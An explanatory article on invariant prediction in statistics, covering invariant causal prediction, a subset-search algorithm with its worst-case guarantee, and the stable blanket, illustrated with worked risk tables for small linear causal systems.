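# Choosing among candidate invariant feature subsets: worst-case selection and stability-weighted averaging

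## Why would a predictor leave out features that help in training?

Invariant prediction is a branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with prediction under conditions other than those that produced the training data. The target, Y, is the quantity to predict, and the features, X1, X2 and so on, are the measurements used to predict it. An ordinary regression uses every feature that lowers the error on the training data, which works as long as future data come from the same source. When the source changes, a feature that used to help can make predictions worse, so that a predictor without it does better. Methods for invariant prediction look for sets of features whose relation to the target stays the same across several data sources, and base the prediction on one or more of those sets.

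Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer who estimates the chance of a claim from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who can query the price online may pick another colour to get a lower premium, which doesn't change the chance of a claim. Colour was therefore a useful feature in the insurer's old data, but it stops being useful once customers react to the price.

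### Environments, risk and causal models

An environment is a condition under which data come from a single distribution, such as a site, a period, an experiment or a population. Some papers say "domain" or "task" instead. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) mentions data from ten countries and economic data split into blocks of consecutive time points. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) models national fertility rates and treats the continents as environments. The analyst has data from some environments but needs the predictor to work in others, such as an eleventh country or next year's economy.

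A predictor f has a separate risk in each environment, which is its expected squared error there, E[(Y − f(X))²]. Pooled regression, the usual baseline, combines the data from all training environments and ignores which environment each point came from. It minimises the average risk across these environments, weighted by their numbers of observations. It does not guard against an environment that is missing from the training data.

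Reasoning about such an environment requires an account of what can change, and most of this literature takes that account from structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, which give the variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term independent of the other noise terms. The sign ":=" in these equations means that a change on the right-hand side alters the variable on the left, but not the other way round. An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the rest alone. Two environments are then the same model under two different interventions, and the standard assumption is that no intervention changes the equation for Y.

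### A system with three features

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, use a small linear system that is enough to show the whole problem:

- X1 := noise
- Y := X1 + noise
- X2 := Y + I + noise
- X3 := Y + noise

The four noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst does not observe the shift I, which is constant within an environment and differs between environments. Suppose there are two training environments of equal size, one with I = +1 and one with I = −1, and a later test environment with I = 10.

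For example, Y could be the temperature of a room, X1 the heater setting, and X2 and X3 the readings of two thermometers. Both readings have some random error, and X2 also has an unrecorded offset that depends on the building.

The pooled regressions follow from a simple rule. X1, X2 and X3 are all noisy readings of Y, and least squares weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance. X1 and X3 each miss Y by a noise term of variance 1. X2 misses it by its own noise plus the shift, and over the pooled training data the shift adds a variance of 1, so the error variance of X2 is 2. With all three features the weights stand in the ratio 1 : ½ : 1, and since they have to sum to one the pooled regression is

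f = 0.4·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0.4·X3.

Substituting the equations of the system into Y − f leaves 0.4 times the noise in Y, minus 0.4 times the noise in X3, minus 0.2 times the noise in X2, minus 0.2·I. The risk in an environment with shift I is the sum of the squares:

0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04·I² = 0.36 + 0.04·I².

That is 0.4 in training and 4.36 at I = 10. Without X2, the regression is ½·X1 + ½·X3, its error is half the difference of two noise terms, and its risk is 0.5 whatever the shift. The remaining subsets work the same way. (If X1 is absent, the mean of Y, which is 0, takes its place as a reading with error variance 2.)

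| Features used | Pooled regression | Risk at shift I | Training, I = ±1 | Test, I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X1 | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | ⅔·X3 | ⅔ | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| X1, X3 | ½·X1 + ½·X3 | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2 | ½·X2 | (3 + I²)/4 | 1 | 25.75 |
| X1, X2 | ⅔·X1 + ⅓·X2 | (5 + I²)/9 | 0.667 | 11.67 |
| X2, X3 | ¼·X2 + ½·X3 | (7 + I²)/16 | 0.5 | 6.69 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.4·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0.4·X3 | 0.36 + 0.04·I² | 0.4 | 4.36 |

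The regression on all three features has the lowest training risk of the eight, but in the test environment its risk is almost nine times that of the regression on X1 and X3. {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} have exactly the same training risk, 0.5, but at I = 10 one still has a risk of 0.5 and the other has 6.69. {X1} and {X2} also have equal training risks but different test risks, as do {X3} and {X1, X2}. Holding out some of the pooled data doesn't help distinguish the subsets in each pair, because they have the same expected score on fresh data from the training environments.

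Leaving X2 out helps only when the shift is large. The regression on all features has a lower error than the one on {X1, X3} as long as 0.36 + 0.04·I² is below 0.5, which holds for shifts of up to about 1.87 in either direction. A test environment with a shift of 1.5 would therefore still favour the full set. Beyond 1.87, the smaller set does better, and the gap grows with the square of the shift. Kühne and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated linear system in which an opponent chose the intervention, within a bound, to hurt the predictor or to lower its output. The predictor that used every variable did well when the bound was tight, but its error rose steeply as the bound loosened.

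How much the shift varied in training also matters. If V is the variance of the shift over the pooled training data, the weight on X2 in the full regression is 1/(3 + 2V), which gives the 0.2 above when V = 1. If the training environments had shifts of +10 and −10, V would be 100 and the weight about 0.005, so the pooled regression would almost entirely drop X2 without the analyst removing it. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, the pooled weights on the unstable features go to zero as the interventions in training grow without limit. The case for removing features deliberately is therefore strongest when the training environments differ only mildly and the test environment may differ a lot.

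### Invariant subsets

{X1, X3} can be singled out in the table without looking at the test column because it is an invariant subset. A set of features S is an invariant subset if the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in every environment under consideration. Some papers use a weaker condition; Pfister and colleagues, for example, require only that the conditional mean of Y stay the same, which is the part that matters for squared error. Both definitions give the same answer in the three-feature system.

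The shift I enters only the equation of X2, and X2 affects no other variable, so the joint distribution of X1, Y and X3 is the same in all environments. Every subset without X2 is therefore invariant: the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}. The empty set counts because the distribution of Y alone does not change. Subsets that contain X2 are not invariant. For example, in an environment with shift I, the expected value of Y given X1 and X2 is (X1 + X2 − I)/2, which depends on I. An analyst who never sees I can still detect this, because the residuals of the pooled regression on X1 and X2 (observed minus predicted Y) average −⅓ in the environment with I = +1 and +⅓ in the other.

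Four subsets are invariant, with risks ranging from 2 down to 0.5. Invariance makes a predictor's performance dependable, but not necessarily good. For example, a predictor based on the empty set is as dependable as any, but it predicts the same number for everyone.

Invariance is also relative to a set of environments. {X1, X3} passes because nothing has so far disturbed X3. Suppose a new environment shifts the second thermometer by 10 and leaves the first alone. The regression on {X1, X3} then has a risk of 25.5, while the regression on {X1} still has a risk of 1. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) say in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that it is a strong assumption that the invariance carries over to the test environment, and that this cannot be checked with training data. They doubt that anything nontrivial can be proved about unseen environments without an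 assumption of this kind.

If no intervention changes the equation of Y, the distribution of Y given all its parents is the same in every environment. The set of parents is therefore invariant under every permitted intervention, including ones that have not happened yet. In the example, the only parent is X1. Bühlmann traces the observation that causes yield invariance to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and notes that inferring causes from invariance is much more recent.

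### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned that reverse inference into a procedure, invariant causal prediction, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. For every subset S of the features, it tests the hypothesis that S is invariant over the training environments, at a chosen error level α, say 5 per cent. One version of the test fits a single pooled regression on S and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. The procedure then reports the features that appear in every subset the test did not reject.

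With probability at least 1 − α, the reported set contains only parents of Y. The true set of parents is invariant, so a valid test accepts it with at least that probability, and when it is accepted, the intersection of the accepted sets cannot contain any other variable. The analyst does not need to know which variables the interventions acted on, or whether the environments differ enough to identify the causes. If the environments do not differ enough, the reported set gets smaller, but the guarantee still holds.

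In the three-feature system, given enough data, the accepted subsets are the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}. No feature belongs to all four, so their intersection is empty. Peters and colleagues point out that the search can stop as soon as the empty set is accepted, because the intersection is then empty whatever other subsets are accepted. This answer is correct in that it contains no false causes, but it leaves out X1.

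Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates two conditions that together make the invariant subsets exactly those that contain every parent of Y and none of its descendants (the variables that Y affects, directly or through others). Across the environments, every subset that contains a descendant must fail the invariance test, and so must every subset that lacks a parent. The example violates both conditions. No environment disturbs X3, a descendant of Y, so {X3} passes the test. X1 has the same distribution in every environment, so leaving it out does not break invariance, and the empty set passes too.

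A third training environment that raises X1 by 3 would fix the second of these failures. The mean of Y also rises by 3, so the empty set is no longer invariant. {X3} is not invariant either, because the expected value of Y at any given value of X3 is now higher by 1. Only {X1} and {X1, X3} remain invariant, so invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, {X1}, which is the one true cause. But using this correct output as the feature set gives a risk of 1, twice the risk of 0.5 that {X1, X3} has in all three training environments and at I = 10.

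Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme case, in which all training environments are identical. The data then provide no evidence about causes, and invariant causal prediction rightly reports no causes. But someone who wants to predict, and who expects future environments to match the training ones, should use every feature. In the three-feature system with I fixed at 0, doing so lowers the risk from 2 to ⅓. Discovering causes and predicting well therefore call for different treatment of the same list of accepted subsets.

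The list can give more causal information than its intersection alone. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that strongly correlated features can leave the intersection empty, so they also report "defining sets". For example, if the parents must be either {X1, X3} or {X2, X3}, then X3 is a parent, and so is one of X1 and X2, even if we can't tell which from the data. This doesn't help when the empty set itself passes, as it does with the two original training environments. Like the intersection, defining sets are also meant to identify causes, not to choose features for prediction.

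### One subset or several

Kühne and colleagues compare two ways to use invariant subsets for prediction, where taking their intersection is the wrong operation. The analyst can pick the subset with the best prediction score among those that pass the invariance test, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do. Or the analyst can average the regressions on several subsets, giving weight only to those that are both stable and predictive, as in the stabilized regression of Pfister and colleagues.

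With unlimited data the two coincide in the three-feature system, since {X1, X3} is the only invariant subset with the lowest risk. With little data they can differ, because the test makes mistakes. The residuals of the regression on all three features average −0.2 in one training environment and +0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each. With ten observations per environment, this difference of 0.4 is about one and a half standard errors, and a test at the 5 per cent level would miss it more often than not. The test would then accept the full set, which would have the best training score of all the accepted subsets. An analyst who picks a single subset by that score would tend to pick the full set, which has a risk of 4.36 at I = 10.

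## How is an invariant subset found, and what does choosing it guarantee?

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues developed the approach of picking a single subset. They first assume the analyst knows an invariant subset and prove what a regression on it guarantees in new environments. They then give a search procedure for the usual case, in which the analyst must find the subset from data.

### The assumptions

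Their starting point is covariate shift, a common assumption in work on changing data. It allows the features to have a different distribution in each environment, as long as the distribution of Y given all the features stays the same. The three-feature system violates it, because the expected temperature at given readings depends on the offset of the thermometer X2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore require the property only of some subset S* of the features:

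- A1: the distribution of Y given the features in S* is the same in every training environment.
- A1′: it is also the same in the test environment.
- A2: the relation is linear, so that Y equals a weighted sum of the features in S* plus a noise term ε. This noise is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment.

Covariate shift is the special case in which S* contains every feature.

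The analyst can test A1, which concerns data they already have, and part of A2. If A1 and A2 both hold, the residuals of the regression on S* have the same distribution in all training environments, and the search procedure below checks this. The analyst cannot test A1′ with any training data, so they cannot tell which of the subsets that satisfy A1 also satisfy A1′.

Support for A1′ has to come from knowledge of the subject, usually causal knowledge. *Learning Transferable Representations* (Rojas-Carulla, 2018), a doctoral thesis that restates the method, gives the example of performance at work as a function of years of good education. That relation could plausibly hold in any country, even though the amount of schooling varies greatly.

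In the three-feature system, {X1} satisfies A2 with a weight of 1, and ε is the noise in Y. If the noise terms are Gaussian, {X1, X3} satisfies A2 with weights of ½ and ½, and ε is half the difference between the noise in Y and the noise in X3. Both subsets also satisfy A1, and they satisfy A1′ in the test environment with I = 10.

A test environment may contain heater settings outside the range in the training data. A linear model can still predict at those settings if the relation really is linear, but a flexible regression has no basis for doing so.

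Searching only subsets can miss a useful stable relation, because the stable quantity may be a combination of features. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which two features contain the same unknown offset and only one of them responds to Y. No subset that contains the responding feature is invariant. The other feature is invariant on its own, but only because it is unrelated to Y, so alone it doesn't help predict Y. The offset cancels in the difference between the two features, which makes the difference stable and informative. A predictor based on the difference has a risk of ⅔ in the training environments, compared with 1 for predicting the mean. *GRIT* (2025) widens the invariance assumption from subsets of features to linear projections of them. But a combination can also lose its stability. In Kühne and colleagues' example, an intervention on only one of the two features stops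 the offset from cancelling, and the predictor then does worse than the mean.

### The worst-case guarantee

Once the analyst has a suitable S*, they fit the predictor by regressing Y on the features in S*, using pooled data from all training environments, and give every other feature a weight of zero. Pooling does no harm because the relation between Y and these features is the same in every environment.

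Theorem 1 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues covers all distributions in which Y given S* has the same distribution as in training. The features in S* can have any distribution, and the other features can relate to Y in any way, provided all these distributions have densities with respect to the same product measure. Under the theorem, no linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk over these distributions than the regression on S*. In a second version, which does not assume A2, no continuous function of the features has a lower worst-case risk than the expected value of Y given S*.

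The proof works by constructing a bad environment for any rival predictor. Let f be the rival, and let Q be any distribution in the family, with density q. Write x_S for the values of the features in S* and x_N for the values of the others. An adversary who knows f can build a new distribution P with the density

p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N).

Under P, the target and the features in S* keep their joint distribution, and the other features keep theirs, but the two groups are now independent, so the other features don't help predict Y. P is still in the family because the distribution of Y given S* is unchanged. If we fix the features outside S* at any values, f is a function of only the features in S*, and under squared error no such function has lower risk than the expected value of Y given S*. The risk of f under P is therefore at least as high as the risk of the regression on S*.

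The regression on S* has the same risk under P as under Q because it ignores the features the adversary scrambled. So for every Q in the family, there is a P under which f has at least as high a risk as the regression on S* has under Q. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least as high as that of the regression on S*.

In the three-feature system with S* = {X1, X3}, the adversary in effect replaces X2 with a reading from an unrelated room that has the same distribution of readings. The regression on all three features, 0.4·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0.4·X3, then has a risk of 0.68 + 0.04·I². With the training shifts of +1 and −1, this is 0.72, up from 0.4 before the swap. The risk of the regression on {X1, X3} stays at 0.5. More generally, under A2 the regression on S* has a risk equal to the variance of ε in every distribution of the family.

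Rojas-Carulla shows the same contrast in a simulation with one cause and one effect of Y. On fresh data from the training distribution, the regression on both features did better, with a log squared error of −2.94 against −1.6 for the regression on the cause alone. Rojas-Carulla then generated 1,000 test environments with random variances for the cause and for the noise in the effect. In these environments, the regression on both features did badly and its errors varied widely, while the errors of the regression on the cause stayed close to the variance of the noise in Y.

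The guarantee is only as relevant as the family of distributions it covers. If the analyst knows that X2 will always be a working thermometer in the right room with an offset below 1.87, the adversary's environment can't occur and the full regression is better. The theorem also applies to {X1} and to the empty set, each with its own family, so, as Kühne and colleagues point out, it does not determine which invariant subset to use.

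### Average error in new environments

Someone who will use a predictor in many places may care more about the average new environment than about the worst one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the two regressions on this criterion in a small Gaussian model (Proposition 2). The features in S* cause Y, and one further feature, Z := γ·Y + noise, depends on Y. The environments differ only in γ, which takes an independent random value in each. For example, Z could be the reading from a sensor whose sensitivity, γ, varies from building to building.

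Suppose first that γ has mean zero. The pooled regression on all features then has an average error in new environments at least as high as that of the regression on S*, because Z has no consistent relation to Y. In a handful of training environments, the values of γ will usually not average exactly zero, so the pooled regression gives Z some weight, which only adds error in new environments. In 10,000 simulations with two training environments each, the pooled regression had the higher expected error, and both the error and its spread grew with the variance of γ.

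If the mean of γ is not zero, Z is informative on average, so the regression on S*, which omits Z, has the lower average error only if γ varies enough between environments. The threshold depends on the mean of γ and on the values γ took in training.

For example, let Y := X1 + noise and Z := γ·Y + noise, where X1 and both noise terms have variance 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 in one training environment and 1.5 in the other. Least squares on the pooled data gives the predictor 0.6·X1 + 0.4·Z. If γ has mean 1 and variance v in new environments, this predictor has an average squared error of 0.52 + 0.32·v, compared with 1 for the regression on X1 alone. The invariant subset, X1, therefore gives a lower average error only when v is above 1.5, which is six times the variance of 0.25 between the two training values.

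This condition is limited because it holds the training values of γ fixed while the new environments vary more and more. With a very large number of training environments, drawn in the same way as the new ones, the pooled regression would have the lowest average error of any linear predictor over all such environments. So when Z is informative on average, the average-error argument for an invariant subset holds only if there are few training environments or the new environments vary more than the training ones.

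X2 in the three-feature system is one such informative feature. Its offset can average zero over buildings, but its reading always rises one for one with the temperature. The average risk of the full regression is 0.36 plus 0.04 times the mean squared offset, I², so {X1, X3} has the lower average risk only if that mean is above 3.5.

### Searching through the subsets

The analyst usually doesn't know S*. Algorithm 1 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues looks for a suitable subset by going through all of them. For each subset S, it does the following:

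1. Regress Y on the features in S, using part of the pooled training data.
2. Compute the residuals on the rest of the data, the validation set, and test whether they have the same distribution in every training environment.
3. Keep S if the p-value of the test is above a threshold δ, such as 0.05.
4. For each subset kept, record the squared error on the validation set.

The algorithm returns the subset with the lowest validation error among those it kept. If no subset passes the test, it returns the one with the largest p-value. Kühne and colleagues call this rule "invariant most-predictive".

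Some rule like this is needed because the test alone will rarely leave just one subset. Even under Patel's two conditions, the full set of parents passes when combined with any other features that Y does not affect. Choosing by validation error suits prediction, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that another application might call for a different criterion.

Using more data for validation makes the test more reliable but leaves less for estimating the regression. Rojas-Carulla recommends keeping most of the data for validation when the model is linear, since its few coefficients are easy to estimate. The simulations below use 40 per cent of the data for fitting.

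Step 2 needs a test for equal distributions, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two. Levene's test, which they suggest for Gaussian data, checks whether the residuals have the same variance in each environment. The other test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure the dependence between the residuals and their environment labels. HSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are, to detect whether residuals from the same environment resemble each other more than residuals from different environments do. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the residuals have the same distribution in every environment, so it can detect differences in mean or shape as well as variance.

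With p features there are 2^p subsets, so the work doubles with every feature added. In reported timings, a search over six features (64 subsets) took 0.067 seconds and one over ten features (1,024 subsets) took 1.57 seconds. Larger problems need a greedy search or a preliminary selection of features. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) instead treats the search as an optimisation problem. A solver finds the subset with the best invariance score, then runs again with that subset excluded to find the next best. Repeating this gives the analyst a ranked list of candidates.

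### The search in the three-feature system

The table shows what Algorithm 1 would compute for the two training environments with I = +1 and I = −1, given enough data to make sampling error negligible.

| Features used | Mean residual, I = +1 | Mean residual, I = −1 | Residual variance in each environment | Validation error | Same distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
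| X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | yes |
| X1, X3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| X2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | no |
| X1, X2 | −0.333 | +0.333 | 0.556 | 0.667 | no |
| X2, X3 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.438 | 0.5 | no |
| X1, X2, X3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | no |

With the HSIC test, the algorithm keeps the first four subsets and returns {X1, X3}, which has the lowest validation error of the four. The subset {X2, X3} has the same validation error but fails the test.

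Levene's test gives a very different result because it compares only variances. The offset moves the residuals up or down without spreading them out, so for every subset the variance is the same in both environments. The test would therefore accept all eight subsets, apart from occasional false rejections, and the algorithm would usually return the full set, which has the lowest validation error and a risk of 4.36 at I = 10.

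A single intercept makes the regression residuals average zero over the pooled data, but their mean within each environment can still differ from zero, as it does in the last four rows. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare only variances, on the grounds that residuals have mean zero if the regression includes an intercept. The invariance test of Peters and colleagues compares means as well as variances, so it would detect the offset. Levene's test, which compares only variances, is adequate when the environments differ in their coefficients or noise levels and each variable has the same mean in every environment, as in the simulations that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues ran.

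### How many training environments the search needed

Those simulations had six features: three causes of Y and three effects of Y. One of the causes also acted directly on the effects. Each environment had its own covariances among the causes, and the strength of the link from Y to its effects combined a part common to all environments with a part specific to each. There were two to six training environments, with 4,000 examples from each. The predictors were tested on new environments generated in the same way, and the whole experiment was repeated 100 times.

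The exhaustive search had a lower error than pooled regression at every number of training environments. According to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, it recovered an invariant set when there were five or more environments. With six, it did as well as a regression that used the true causes. Each new environment adds a test that a wrong subset can fail, so fewer subsets are accepted.

Pooled regression also improved as environments were added, because it gave less weight to features whose relation to Y kept changing. Two other methods in the comparison, which transform the features so that their distribution is similar in all environments, did poorly. Rojas-Carulla suggests that this is because the distributions of the causes themselves differed greatly between environments, so similarity of feature distributions was the wrong kind of stability to seek.

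The true causes are the right benchmark in this simulation because the links from Y to all three of its effects change between environments. In other systems they can be too weak a benchmark, as X1 is in the three-feature system. The figure of six environments is also specific to this simulation's design. Two environments are enough in the three-feature system, given plenty of data and a test that is sensitive to the mean.

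### Effects of Y that stay in the chosen subset

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also ran an experiment with six features, three of them non-causal, and varied which of those three changed between the training environments. When none changed, the algorithm always chose all six features. When one, two or all three changed, it left out the changed features in a large share of the 100 repetitions and usually kept the others.

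The selection rule retains a non-causal feature that behaves the same way in all training environments, because the feature lowers the validation error and keeps the residuals invariant across those environments. The algorithm therefore keeps X3 in the three-feature system, and the reduction in error lasts as long as the second thermometer works as before. If the test environment is the first to disturb that thermometer, A1′ fails for {X1, X3} and the theorem no longer covers the chosen predictor.

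Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest a more cautious option for such cases: reporting the predictions of all the accepted subsets. If a subset satisfies A1′, a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ, and the list then includes its prediction. For example, suppose the heater setting X1 is 1 and the thermometer X3 reads 3. The four accepted subsets predict 0 (no features), 1 (X1), 2 (X3) and 2 (both). If a fault adds 9 to the thermometer reading, the predictions become 0, 1, 8 and 6.5. The algorithm would report only 6.5, whereas the full list shows that the answer now depends heavily on whether X3 is still reliable. The drawback is that the user gets a range instead of a single number, and in this system the range always includes the plain average of Y because the empty set is also accepted.

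### When the test environment supplies some labels

If the analyst has a small labelled sample from the test environment, they can also test A1′, and they have less reason to ignore the features outside S*. Suppose the test building has an offset of 10 and the analyst can learn this from the labels. X2 minus 10 is then as good a reading as the other two, and the average of all three has a risk of ⅓, below the 0.5 of {X1, X3}. But a small sample may be too noisy to estimate a regression on all the features, so it would help to use the training data too.

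Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do this by deleting the unstable features (those outside S*) from the training environments, keeping them in the test environment, and treating the deleted values as missing data. They then fit one multivariate Gaussian distribution to all the data by maximum likelihood, using the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM fills in the missing features with their expected values given Y and the features in S*, tracking the uncertainty in these values, and then re-estimates the covariance matrix from the completed data. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The analyst then computes the regression of Y on all the features from the covariance matrix. If several subsets pass the invariance test, the analyst runs this procedure for each and picks the one with the lowest cross-validation error on the labelled test data.

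The paper proves that the setup is coherent, meaning that for each training environment there is a distribution that agrees with the real one on Y and S*, and in which the relation between Y and all the features matches the test environment. It gives no guarantee that the resulting predictor outperforms one fitted to the test sample alone.

Their evidence for it comes from simulations with six environments. With 900 examples from each environment and the true causes as S*, the method had a lower error than a separate regression for each environment in a large proportion of 100 repetitions, and when its error was higher, the difference was small. The method also did well when the search chose the subset, but its error did not differ significantly from those of the other leading methods, including an established technique for learning features shared between tasks.

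## Which invariant subset predicts best?

Algorithm 1 finds a good invariant subset by trying them all, and the worst-case theorem behind it applies to every invariant subset. Neither shows which kinds of features the best subset contains. Pfister and colleagues identify these features for an analyst who knows the causal graph, which has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. They call the resulting subset the stable blanket.

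### Building the stable blanket

The name comes from the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about Y within one distribution. In a graph without loops or hidden variables, the Markov blanket consists of the parents of Y, its children (the variables it affects directly) and the children's other parents. These other parents are included because they can add information about Y once the children are known. For example, suppose sunlight falls on a thermometer and raises its reading, but does not warm the room. Sunlight alone is useless for predicting the room temperature, but it helps alongside the thermometer because it accounts for part of the reading.

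As long as nothing changes, no predictor beats a regression on the Markov blanket. But some children of Y may have equations that differ between environments, as X2 does in the three-feature system. The stable blanket leaves these out:

1. Find the intervened children of Y, meaning the children whose own equations the interventions can change.
2. Remove them and all their descendants. Kühne and colleagues call the removed features the forbidden descendants of Y.
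3. From what is left, keep the parents of Y, its remaining children and those children's other parents.

In the three-feature system, X2 is the only intervened child and has no descendants. Removing it leaves the parent X1 and the child X3, so the stable blanket is {X1, X3}.

Kühne and colleagues use a larger graph with five features, unrelated to the thermometers. In its linear version, all noise terms are independent with variance 1:

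- X2 := noise
- X1 := 1.1·X2 + 0.3·noise
- Y := X1 + 0.8·X2 + 0.4·noise
- X3 := 1.2·Y + 0.5·noise
- X4 := 1.4·Y + 0.55·X2 + 0.2·noise
- X5 := 1.3·X4 + 0.2·noise

Interventions can change the equations of X1 and X4. Of these, only X4 is a child of Y, so X4 and its descendant X5 are forbidden. The parents of Y are X1 and X2, and its remaining child, X3, has no other parent. The stable blanket is therefore {X1, X2, X3}. It includes X1 despite the interventions because X1 is a parent of Y.

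The noise terms determine how well each group of features predicts Y. A regression on the two parents has a risk of 0.16, the variance of the noise in Y. Adding X3 lowers the risk to 0.083. Adding X4 as well lowers it to 0.016 if nobody intervenes on X4, but a constant shift in X4 of more than about 0.45 raises the risk above 0.083.

### Why it is invariant

The proof uses d-separation, a rule for reading independence off a graph. Add a node I for the intervention, with arrows into the variables it changes. A path between I and Y is any chain of arrows that connects them, in whatever direction the arrows point. A node on the path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A set S blocks the path in either of two cases:

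- The path contains a non-collider that is in S.
- The path contains a collider, and neither that collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

If S blocks every path between I and Y, it d-separates them. The distribution of Y given S then does not depend on I, so S is invariant.

Colliders behave differently from other nodes because knowing a common effect links its causes. A thermometer's offset is independent of the room temperature, but once we know that the thermometer reads 25 degrees, a larger offset implies a colder room. Knowing a rounded copy of the reading creates the same link, so step 2 removes the descendants too.

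Any path from I to Y has to reach Y through a parent or a child, and the stable blanket blocks it either way:

- *Through a parent.* The parent is in the blanket and is not a collider, since its arrow points away from it and into Y.
- *Through a forbidden child.* No arrow points into I, so the path must contain a collider somewhere. The collider nearest to Y is the forbidden child itself or one of its descendants, and step 2 has removed all of these.
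- *Through a remaining child.* If the child is not a collider on the path, it blocks the path because it is in the blanket. If it is a collider, the next node along is another of its parents. That parent is in the blanket and is not a collider, so it blocks the path.

The third case gives another reason to keep the children's other parents. Suppose sunlight falls on the thermometer X3, and some buildings are much sunnier than others. The set {X1, X3} is then no longer invariant, because the same reading means a colder room in a sunny building than in a shaded one. Adding a measurement of sunlight to the set restores invariance.

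### The lowest average loss

Pfister and colleagues show in Theorem 3.5 that the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error of all invariant subsets when the environments are pooled. Other invariant subsets, such as the blanket plus an irrelevant feature, can match it.

Kühne and colleagues derive the theorem under an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise only because effects cancel. For example, the assumption fails if the three-feature system also includes a corrected reading, C := X2 − I + noise, which subtracts the exact offset from the second thermometer's reading. Step 2 removes C because it is a descendant of X2. But the offset cancels, so {X1, X3, C} is invariant, and its risk of 0.4 is lower than the stable blanket's 0.5. If the subtraction were even slightly off, the set would not be invariant.

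The contents of the blanket depend on which variables the interventions can reach. In the three-feature system the possibilities are:

| Equations that interventions can change | Stable blanket | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| none, or only X1 | X1, X2, X3 | 0.333 |
| X2 | X1, X3 | 0.5 |
| X3 | X1, X2 | 0.5 |
| X2 and X3, with or without X1 | X1 | 1 |

Pfister and colleagues point out that without interventions, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket. If interventions act on every variable except Y, all of Y's children drop out and only its parents remain. Using only the parents is therefore the right choice if every effect of Y is expected to become unreliable, but otherwise it sacrifices predictive accuracy unnecessarily.

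The non-stable blanket consists of the features in the Markov blanket but outside the stable blanket. It is {X2} in the three-feature system and {X4} in the five-feature one. X5 is also forbidden, but it is not in the Markov blanket because it adds no information about Y once X4 is known. The non-stable blanket contains no parents of Y, so Pfister and colleagues suggest it as a rough guide to what lies downstream of Y, and the stable blanket as a rough guide to the causes of Y.

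They also state that no set containing a member of the non-stable blanket can d-separate Y from the interventions. This is true of the forbidden children, but not always of the children's other parents. If sunlight affects only the faulty thermometer X2, it belongs to the non-stable blanket because it is useful only for interpreting X2. But a set that includes sunlight and leaves out X2 is still invariant, although sunlight doesn't help predict Y there.

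An analyst without the graph can still aim for the stable blanket, because under faithfulness it is a most predictive invariant subset, and Algorithm 1 searches for such a subset. Pfister and colleagues also require that whenever Y depends on an intervention given some subset, the conditional mean of Y given that subset differs between the training environments. The two original training environments fail this condition if someone later disturbs X3.

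### The lowest loss in every environment

Theorem 3.5 concerns an average over environments, so it leaves open whether some other subset does better in a particular one. Kühne and colleagues address this in their Lemma 2. The stable-blanket predictor is the expected value of Y given the features in the blanket, and they show that its risk in every environment is no higher than that of any predictor that does not use the forbidden descendants.

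The lemma is also stronger than Theorem 3.5 because it covers every function of the permitted features, including one tuned to the test environment, whereas the theorem compares only regressions on invariant subsets. In the three-feature system with Gaussian noise, no predictor that uses only X1 and X3 can achieve a risk below 0.5 at I = 10, even if it is fitted to unlimited labelled data from that building. The lemma holds for any loss that the mean of Y minimises, such as squared error or, for yes-or-no targets, log loss.

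The proof has three steps:

1. Let N be the set of all features that are not forbidden. The path argument above works for N as well as for the stable blanket, so both sets are invariant.
2. The stable blanket d-separates Y from the rest of N. Once we know the features in the blanket, the others in N add nothing, so the expected value of Y given N equals its expected value given the blanket.
3. In any single environment, the best function of the features in N is the expected value of Y given N. By steps 1 and 2, this is the stable-blanket predictor, and it is the same function in every environment.

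The parents of Y are never forbidden, because a parent that descended from a child of Y would create a cycle. The lemma therefore applies to the regression on the parents, so the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment. In the five-feature system, the blanket's risk is 0.083, about half the parents' risk of 0.16. The lemma does not cover predictors that use forbidden features, and these can do better than the blanket. For example, the full regression in the three-feature system has a risk of 0.36 at I = 0. Comparing the blanket with all predictors requires further assumptions.

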